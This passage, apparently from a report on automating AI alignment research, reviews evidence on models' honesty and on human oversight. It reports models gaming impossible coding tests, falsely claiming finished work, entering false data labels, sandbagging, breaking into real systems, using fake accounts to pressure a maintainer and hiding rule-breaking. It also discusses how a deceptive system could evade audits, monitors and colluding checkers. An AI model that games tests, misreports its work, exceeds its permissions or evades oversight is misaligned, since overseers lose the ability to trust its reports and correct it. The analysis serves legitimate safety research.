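Small errors can add up in ordinary work too. If a coding agent makes 100 changes that each slow a website down by 1%, the site takes 2.7 times as long to load. A reviewer who considers a 1% delay acceptable would be right to approve any one of them. To find the problem, someone has to measure the whole website, which is a separate task from reviewing each change.

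### Letting a benchmark decide

Judging work by an objective test is one way to avoid the weaknesses of human approval. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), present this as a comparatively safe way to automate alignment research, citing Bowkis and colleagues in support. In their project, part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and leaking private information.

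For each fault, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept another benchmark secret from them. The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten faults. The gains also carried over to larger models. In a separate trial, one of Anthropic's models trained an early version of a stronger model. That early version then scored 65% in a behavioural audit, while the released version scored 72% after the company's full alignment training.

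The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the faults. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores is also partly due to luck, and some agents exploited this. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score. None of the flagged methods was among those reported.

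These results are a good reply for faults that people can measure. They show that selection produces real improvement when the test is hard to pass without it. But the test has to be broad, because when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains didn't carry over to others.

The project's check for side effects shows how losses can accumulate below a test's detection threshold. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the check used only 200 questions on following instructions, so it could detect only drops of at least roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, though all ten made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A single drop could be chance, but a drop with every method probably isn't. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't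 show that abilities are unchanged.

They also accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise or to faults without a benchmark. Somebody has to decide which faults to measure and whether a benchmark captures them, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of judgement. An objective benchmark protects against a reviewer's blind spots when she judges the results, but those blind spots can still affect her choice of benchmark.

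The secret benchmark suggests a more general precaution, keeping some checks out of training. In the example of the 1,000 outputs, the falling rejection rate was misleading, but a thorough audit of 100 approved outputs would have found about 14 with flaws. If the company then used the audit's findings to train the agent, the agent would be optimised to pass that audit too, and the company would need a fresh one to learn how good the work was.

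### Learning from mistakes that got through

Some hidden flaws come to light later. If a company acts on the agent's report about why customers abandon payments and they keep abandoning them, somebody will eventually question the report. A security hole becomes visible once an attacker uses it. Such experience can also correct the approval signal, because the next reviewer will know what to look for. For most work this is probably the best reply to the argument from selection, though it means accepting some losses in order to learn from them.

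Bowkis and colleagues answer that alignment research lacks safe repeated trials, because a single overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system. The plan also repeats that risk with every generation. If each assessment had a 2% chance of an undetected error, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in ten generations would be about 18%. One bad assessment could also lead to errors in later ones, since the system it let through would help produce them.

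The answer is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm. With weaker systems, developers can recover from mistakes, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. The plan relies on each generation being only slightly more capable than the last, so that lessons from one still apply to the next. Nobody knows whether those lessons will still apply once systems are better than people at the research.

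People can at least practise reviewing safely. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts problems that experts can already judge, or having agents redo finished research whose results they haven't seen. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Such trials would show how often a review process fails and on what kinds of error. But they can cover only errors that someone already knows how to recognise, so they would be less informative about arguments that no human expert can follow.

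## What changes when the system is deceptive

In the exercise Bowkis and colleagues propose, an agent hides errors because people asked it to. A system that hid errors for reasons of its own could put them wherever reviewers were least likely to look. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, a 2026 user study, most developers didn't notice deliberate sabotage by a coding agent. How much this matters in practice depends on whether AI systems deceive people without being told to, and on what kind of deception they use.

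People use "deceptive" for several kinds of behaviour. A model may report work it hasn't done, to get credit for a task. It may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Or it may scheme to pursue a hidden objective. There is plenty of evidence that models make false reports, but little that they scheme.

### False reports of finished work

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests for covert action. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites a similar result from Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks.

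The trade publication R&D World reports that METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July 2026, but the model cheated so often that METR couldn't produce a figure. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, misrepresented its work about a quarter as often as Sol on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When a search tool was unavailable, Astra failed to mention this a tenth as often as Sol.

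Apollo also gave both models a simulated research project on the welfare of AI systems. Sol entered false data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra entered none in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do. But when asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim or held back a correction. A reviewer who asks an agent whether it did the work may therefore get a second false report.

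The rates are lower on ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents, had Astra and Sol each redo the last step in a simulation, and used an AI monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged serious problems, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's attempts (0.06%) and 73 of Sol's (0.13%). It flagged milder problems, such as overstating success, in 13.6% of Astra's attempts and 19.5% of Sol's. The monitor relied mainly on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed misbehaviour that didn't appear there.

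Training for approval can make a model's honest errors more convincing, but here the model had information showing that the work was unfinished. These false reports are still often easy to expose. If the agent claims that a program works, the reviewer can run it. The danger is greatest when reviewers read only the agent's summary or cannot test the claim.

### Behaviour when a model suspects a test

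Models increasingly mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo found this in 11.7% of samples from an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3% from an early GPT-5.4 and 22.1% from GPT-5.5. In later tests with more reasoning, the rate was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra, and Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort. Transformer, an AI news site, points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so its true rate of test awareness may be higher. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always voice its awareness of a test.

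A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, but it's hard to tell whether the recognition affected its behaviour. Apollo checked GPT-5.5 for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly. In one test the model had an incentive to score below 50%, and it scored 99.6%. Its reasoning showed clear signs of test awareness in 52% of those samples, and in none of the samples without the incentive. In some samples the model identified the test as one for sandbagging. A model that would sandbag in other circumstances might have produced the same score, so the score doesn't establish that the model is honest.

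Anthropic has looked for a more direct link by examining signals inside its models. In 43% of the test conversations it audited with Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32% with Claude Opus 5, it found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The choices could have made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

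It is also uncertain whether training removes deception. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo used training to reduce covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that models also became more aware of being tested, which can suppress visible scheming without changing the aims behind it. Some of the reduction may therefore appear only in tests.

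However, Astra's better behaviour doesn't seem to come only from spotting tests, unless it often spots them without saying so. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

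A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises, Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have behaved better if the targets had been real.

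That excuse is weaker for Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its arguments that the targets were simulated were often invalid. They found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

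### Little evidence of scheming

By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four of these break-ins. In each exercise, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found that no model had tried to hide its actions or had pursued a goal beyond the exercise. One model stopped its attack when it worked out that the target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points.

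Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence against this. Anthropic attributes this to recklessness and biased reasoning. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when the evidence was clearer, but it stopped what it was doing only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests that a model's answers to an overseer can depend on who it expects to read them, even when it isn't scheming.

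A separate case limits what we can conclude from the lack of concealment. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 had created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, into accepting malicious code (AISI, 2026). Nobody was harmed, but the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model was willing to deceive a stranger, though apparently to complete its assigned exercise.

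An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, sometimes hid its rule-breaking. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes an explanation that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. This behaviour is covert, but it doesn't meet the definition of scheming, which requires a hidden objective. It still harms oversight because the reviewer gets a false picture of what happened.

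Evaluators who looked for scheming itself have found little. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports the same result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings are relative to earlier models, so they are reassuring only to the extent that those models were safe. The UK institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. In OpenAI's simulation, neither Astra nor Sol received the highest severity rating, which is for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan.

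Clear instructions also seem to matter more than one would expect if the models were pursuing secret aims. In the institute's simulated security exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This looks more like a model interpreting its permissions too broadly than one pursuing a secret aim, although Astra often considered that the targets might be simulated.

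All this is better evidence against widespread, clumsy scheming than against careful scheming. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence about its alignment either way, because the model recognised so many tests and Apollo had only three days. Astra also has some of the abilities a schemer would need. When OpenAI told it to do badly on tests without being noticed, it could get past monitors built to catch that. No one knows whether any current model would do this without instructions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models have unknown, severe misalignment that shows up across most situations, but lists undetected test awareness among the limitations of its assessment.

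### What a clean record can show

Suppose a developer has checked hundreds of an agent's outputs and found nothing wrong. The argument that this can't establish the agent's honesty has three steps:

1. A clean record of checked outputs supports trust in unchecked ones only if the two are alike.
2. A deceptive system can make them differ.
3. So a clean record can't rule out that the system is deceptive.

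When the record of checked outputs is the only evidence, it is hard to dispute that conclusions about unchecked outputs depend on the two being alike. The rule of three relies on the same assumption. Someone who knows more, such as how the developers trained the system, may have another reason to expect the unchecked outputs to be like the checked ones.

Whether a deceptive system can make the audited outputs differ from the rest depends on how the developer chooses what to check. If she reads every change to the payment code but never reads the maintenance scripts, the agent could learn this from her comments. It could also treat an approval prompt as a sign that somebody may look. But if she waits until the work is finished and then picks outputs at random, no system can know in advance which ones she will pick. The audited outputs will then be representative of the rest, whatever the agent's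 motives, so random audits defeat the simplest version of the argument.

A deceptive system can choose errors that a reviewer would miss even if she looked, or wait for an opportunity unlike anything in the record. An agent might run 10,000 harmless commands on test data and then get access to the live customer database for the first time. Random checks of those commands don't cover what it does with the live database. The agent can exploit this without recognising audits, as long as it recognises that the new situation is different.

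The conclusion also needs a qualification, because a deceptive system that isn't perfectly careful will leave some evidence. Let $r$ be the chance that it recognises a check and behaves well, $m$ the share of other cases in which it misbehaves, and $c$ the reviewer's catch rate. Assume that an honest system never misbehaves in this way. After $n$ independent clean checks, the odds that the system is honest rise by a factor of

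$$\frac{1}{\left[1-(1-r)\,m\,c\right]^n}.$$

The table shows the odds that a system is honest after 300 checks that find no misbehavior. It assumes that the odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of honesty, that a deceptive system would misbehave in 5% of the cases it classifies as unchecked, and that the reviewer catches half of the misbehavior in the outputs she checks.

| Share of checks the system recognises | Factor | Odds that it is honest |
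|---|---|---|
| None | about 2,000 | about 18,000 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 19 to 1 |
| 99% | 1.08 | 9.7 to 1 |
| All | 1 | 9 to 1 |

The same 300 checks can provide almost conclusive evidence or none, and nothing in the record shows which. If the system waits for a rare opportunity to misbehave, $m$ is close to zero in ordinary work, so the factor is close to 1 even if the system never recognises a check.

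Current models are far from perfect at hiding deception, and people can learn a lot from catching a system that falsely reports finished work in 29% of samples. This is less reassuring if developers then train away only the deception they catch. But the argument gives no reason to suspect a system either. In the last row of the table, the odds of honesty are still 9 to 1, the same as before anyone checked. Someone who wants better odds needs a different kind of evidence, such as an audit of the model itself.

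### Low stakes and high stakes

How much that uncertainty matters depends on how much harm a single bad action can do. Paul Christiano distinguishes low-stakes situations, in which a few decisions matter little, from high-stakes ones, in which a single failure could be irreversible. When stakes are low, people can keep the total damage small by finding bad decisions afterwards and retraining the system on what they have learned, so they don't need to know beforehand whether the system is honest.

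An audit shows the difference. Suppose a company audits 5% of an agent's actions at random, and an audit catches 14% of the harmful ones it examines, about the same share as Anthropic's testers refused. The chance of catching any one harmful action is

$$0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.007,$$

or 0.7%. If the agent takes $k$ harmful actions and the audits are independent, the chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.993^k$.

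| Harmful actions | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 6.8% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 430 | 95% |

On average, the agent would take about 143 harmful actions before the company caught one. If each takes ten minutes to repair, repairing them all would take about 24 hours, which many companies could accept. After catching one, the company can search the agent's other actions for more and decide whether to keep using the agent. If any of the 143 could destroy the only copy of the customer database, the audit is of little use.

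Better auditing of the same kind doesn't solve this. Checking every action would raise the chance of catching a single harmful one from 0.7% to 14%. Perfect auditors who looked at only 5% of actions would raise it to 5%. The company can reliably stop one irreversible action only if it checks every action of that kind beforehand and catches nearly all the harmful ones.

The calculation also overstates how well audits protect against a scheming agent. If the agent kept to the kinds of harm that auditors never catch, it could take any number of harmful actions undetected. Even if every action carried the same 0.7% risk of being caught, an agent that expected people to shut it down when caught would have a reason to avoid a hundred small offences and take that risk on one large offence instead. Audits might then reduce frequent, minor sabotage but do little to prevent the worst case.

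People also don't always find problems quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic identified its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts that included another break-in, from January, which the company identified only after assembling more transcripts in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. Searches like these can reveal a great deal about past behaviour, but they came too late to prevent the break-ins at the affected companies.

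A decision is also low-stakes only if somebody can eventually recognise the harm it causes. Suppose an agent that helps with safety research does each task slightly worse than it could. No single task matters much, and every result looks like an honest attempt, but over a year the small losses could add up until the research misses a serious danger. Anthropic's risk report calls this "diffuse sandbagging" and treats it separately from other reversible threats and from irreversible ones. Retraining can't correct it if nobody knows which results were deliberately poor.

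### When the author's motives don't matter

Even a scheming system can do some work that people can safely accept. Its motives don't matter if everything people need from an output is in the output itself and a check can establish it. A machine-checked proof of an agreed statement meets this condition, unless the checker is faulty. So does a converted invoice file, if a trusted program confirms that every field matches the original. The system could refuse to do the work or do it slowly, but it couldn't get a wrong answer accepted.

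Most software doesn't meet the condition, even though any hidden flaw is in the code and could be found there. Passing the tests shows that the program does certain things, but the company also needs it not to do others. A reviewer has more to rule out when a program has access to more, so a small function that only calculates a number, with an exact specification and no access to files or the network, comes much closer to meeting the condition.

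To check experimental research, people need some information that isn't in the output. A table of results can look the same whether the agent ran one honest experiment or reported the best of fifty. Apollo's test with the false data labels is an example, because a label doesn't show whether the agent examined the data before entering the label. A reviewer can repeat the experiment on fresh data, which removes much of the need to trust the agent, but then she is judging more than the report.

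Tests of what a model can do are even harder to interpret. A low score on a test of a dangerous ability might mean that the model lacks the ability or that it sandbagged by deliberately underperforming, and its wrong answers could be identical either way. A high score is easier to interpret because a model that didn't cheat can't solve problems beyond its ability, however much it tries to look capable. The model's motives therefore matter most on tests where a low score would be reassuring.

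The developer can compare each figure in the report on why customers abandon a payment with the payment records, and this check doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. But the agent may have found a second cause and left it out because it would have changed the recommendation. Nothing in the report's eleven pages would show this, so she would have to go through the records herself or have some other reason to believe that the agent had reported what it found.

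## Whether AI help makes human checking reliable

A second AI system could help the developer by searching the payment records. If it found a cause that the report had left out, it could show her the relevant payments, and she would only have to look at those. Most proposals for *scalable oversight*, methods meant to let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided, follow this pattern. An AI searches, and the person answers an easier question than whether the whole output is good.

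In Leike's software bug example from *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a second model gives the reviewer an input that makes the program fail, and she only has to try it. She doesn't have to trust the second model, because a false alarm only wastes her time. But if it reports no bugs, she has nothing to try and must rely on its skill and honesty.

### Critique, decomposition and debate

In *critique*, a model lists an output's flaws and the person checks each one. Leike describes a way to test whether this helps. Researchers add a subtle flaw to a real answer and show people either the original or the flawed version, with or without an AI's critiques. In an experiment with summaries, people found more flaws with the critiques, though the effect was fairly small. One weakness of the test is that an AI might detect that somebody has tampered with an answer without understanding what is wrong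 with it.

*Decomposition* splits a hard question into smaller ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, answer them, and rate its confidence in each answer. People answered the parts where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. On the questions where the model had been least confident, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for long texts and by 10 for facts that needed a web search, but fell by almost 42 for graduate-level science. Each figure comes from at most about 30 questions. For the long texts, the model passed only 0.5% of the parts to people, so human answers probably contributed little to the gain.

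Decomposition didn't help at all with detecting deception. The model would split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening and leave out the question of whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the more convincing one. The hope is that lies are easier to refute than to defend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known technologies, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. In each of three rounds, each copy wrote up to 100 words and saw the other's argument only after finishing its own. Human judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate.

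With debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started low partly because about half of the judges held a false belief about the topic, as the researchers had intended, and it ended not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Debate still did better than a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asked questions. Accuracy with the adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar difference for claims about COVID-19: accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with an adviser.

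Earlier experiments were less consistent. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a source text that the judge couldn't. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer directly.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

AI help can raise a reviewer's average accuracy just by getting her to agree with an AI that is usually right. For oversight, her accuracy when the AI is wrong matters more.

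In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers tested nine ways of showing people some or all of the fact-checker's work, and compared each with giving them no help. They looked most closely at 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was low and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

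When the AI was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing the verdict alone, without reasons or a confidence score, did no statistically significant harm. Quotations may be safer because they can still be sound and useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

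The quotations no longer helped in a later round, when the same pool of raters had become more practised and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, the fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than people without help.

Xu and colleagues tested a different kind of help, in which people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the model was least sure, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. That seems a little strong, since people did no worse than they would have unaided. But they tended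 to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites these two studies as support for showing people the AI's evidence without its verdict. A study of default judgments complicates that advice. In these judgments, a court rules for the party that sued because the other side never responded. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt cases from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements. For half the reviews, they used an assistant that gave a verdict on each requirement, along with quotations from the file that a program had matched to the original text.

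Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than unaided students. They sometimes accepted a wrong verdict on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also caught more of the defects in the cases. The published rates imply that they found 75 of 89, compared with 67 for unaided students. No group saw the quotations without the verdict, so withholding the verdict might have worked even better.

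One reason the results differ is how often the AI was right. Let $a$ be the share of cases where it is right, $g$ the accuracy people gain there, and $\ell$ the accuracy they lose where it is wrong. The overall change is

$$a\,g - (1-a)\,\ell.$$

If the AI is right 60% of the time, a 15-point loss in reviewers' accuracy on the cases it gets wrong cancels a 10-point gain on the cases it gets right. If it is right 95% of the time, cancelling the same gain would take a loss of 190 points, which is impossible. The DeepMind and GPT-5-mini results come from cases chosen because the AI was unsure, while the court assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight, because a reviewer who copies an AI that is right 95% of the time will be 95% accurate but catch none of its mistakes.

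The court task was also easier to check. A case file is about 55 pages long, so finding the date of the last payment takes a while, but a student who has the quotation and page number can confirm the date in seconds. The largest gains came on requirements like this one. For the report on why customers abandon a payment, a checker could use the same kind of help to confirm the figures, but could not tell from a quotation whether the recommendation is good.

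### Who checks the checker

The assistant's work may need checking too. Proving that a program has a bug can take a complicated test, and the test may have bugs of its own, so the reviewer may want another assistant to examine it. Leike sorts tasks into levels to deal with this. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, level-two tasks with an assistant they trained on level-one tasks, and level-three tasks with an assistant they trained on level-two tasks.

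He admits that people soon reach a point where they can't tell when to trust the assistant. A system might also learn to recognise which tasks its overseers can't judge, and act without constraint on those. He still thinks level two alone would get people very far. It would cover alignment research whose flaws people could confirm once somebody pointed them out.

The regress of checks matters less if each check is easier than the last. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model correctly answered 46% of school-leaving exam questions in mathematics. People who assessed its answers reached 53%, and people who assessed its critiques reached 56%. These gains are encouraging but small, and exam questions have definite answers.

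Leaving the middle steps to AI judges may not work as well. When Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models weaker than the debaters, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Most of the other models showed no clear change when the researchers gave them no prior belief about the topic.

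A longer chain also can't help with a flaw that the author and every critic miss, because there is no critique of it for anyone to judge. How often this happens depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. If two checkers accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

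Two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims would accept 1% of the same false claims if their errors were independent, but 4.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used simple detectors that read whether a model internally treats a claim as true. The average correlation between models was lower across families, at 0.26, than within them. But pairs from different families both accepted a false claim almost as often (8.9%) as pairs from the same family (9.8%). With another type of detector, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Choosing more accurate checkers mattered more than choosing unrelated ones.

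A checker can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is also larger, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, a checker who doesn't know the answer can't distinguish their agreement from agreement on the truth.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth, if the average correlation between their errors is $r$, is roughly

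$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better.

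This study counted an answer as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of the sentences. Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found that a panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes but outperformed each individual judge.

Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers can therefore create false confidence. Cheap automated checks make more work look verified but miss the errors that the checker shares with the model that did the work.

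### Pooling criticisms instead of counting votes

Studies with planted errors are more encouraging. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

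These results are compatible with the findings on panels, because pooling criticisms differs from voting. If only one of nine models finds a flaw, a vote will miss it, but pooling can catch it as long as a person can confirm it. Pooling also produces more false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI and human reviews of published papers. The AI reviewers were competitive with the best human ones, but they made more factual mistakes, and their points overlapped with each other far more than the human reviewers' points did.

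In Litvak's study, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions he had made by deleting information from the paper. The developer faces the same difficulty if her agent left a second cause out of its report. Another AI is more likely to find the missing cause if she gives it the payment records as well as the report.

### Drexler's answer to the regress

The researcher Eric Drexler thinks people can get trustworthy answers from AI systems without trusting any of them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes that competing systems suggest plans, others look for problems in the plans, and people choose one. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps while separate systems monitor the agents and report to people. He accepts that each system might try to deceive people, so the danger is that they all cooperate to do it. He lists conditions that make this collusion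 easier or harder.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
| Communication | Free | Through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and mostly hidden |
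| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared by all | Not shared |

Drexler argues that it is practical to use several critics, limit which components exchange information, and apply a fixed model to successive problems without letting it keep any memory between them. Developers already have reasons to take these measures, since they are often good engineering anyway. With these measures in place, one honest critic can be enough to expose a deception.

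This is a strong reply to the claim that clever systems will inevitably conspire, but a weaker one to the problem of shared blind spots. Kohli's nine judges had no contact with one another and nothing to gain, yet they made many of the same mistakes. Limited communication and one-off decisions don't remove errors that models have picked up from similar data and training methods. Only the condition on similarity addresses these errors directly, and it is one of the hardest to meet. Models from different companies are easy to pair, but the results of Gorbett and colleagues suggest that they may not be different enough.

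Current systems may not meet several of the other conditions either. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and presumably much the same aims, so they hardly count as a large number of systems. A copy reviewing another copy's work might let a deception pass even if the two never communicated. Coding agents work over many steps and can see the results of earlier ones. Drexler also wants systems to be trained without much general knowledge of their circumstances, but today's models know enough to recognise many tests.

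Some evidence suggests that his conditions matter even when nobody is trying to deceive. After their debates, Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss the answer. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the correct one 27.8% of the time. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Similar judges who can talk freely may therefore do better if they vote separately.

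His design also depends on a final human judge who can tell which critic is right. If the honest critic can point to a line of code, the judge can confirm the claim. But if the critics disagree about whether a theory of how AI agents behave is sound, the judge has two persuasive arguments and no way to test them, as in a debate.

### What a person adds to a better checker

Automated checkers already outperform people on some tasks. Anthropic's classifier did so with dangerous commands, and DeepMind's fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

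People still improved accuracy when they judged the 280 sentences on which the AI was not confident. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the majority view of several people decided those sentences and the AI's verdict decided the rest. Giving those people the AI's quotations raised it to 91.3%, which is about 29% fewer errors than the AI made alone. This worked because the AI's confidence was a good indicator of when it was wrong.

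AI help often doesn't make human checking reliable. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have added 8.9 points to the model's accuracy. The best method in the study added 0.4 points. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet these were among the questions where people could add most, because they recognised patterns from everyday fraud and manipulation, while the model was better at technical threats. The participants weren't experts, who might have added more.

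Jain and colleagues give two further reasons to keep people involved. First, people are the authority on what they want. The developer, for example, can decide that a small delay is acceptable but a leaked password is not. An AI may not be able to predict such preferences in a situation that is new to everyone. Second, an AI checker might itself scheme. A person who is worse than the checker at finding errors could still notice this if she sometimes judges the work without its help. If she always sees its verdict first, she is more likely to repeat its mistakes than to discover them.

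## What has to be secured apart from checking outputs

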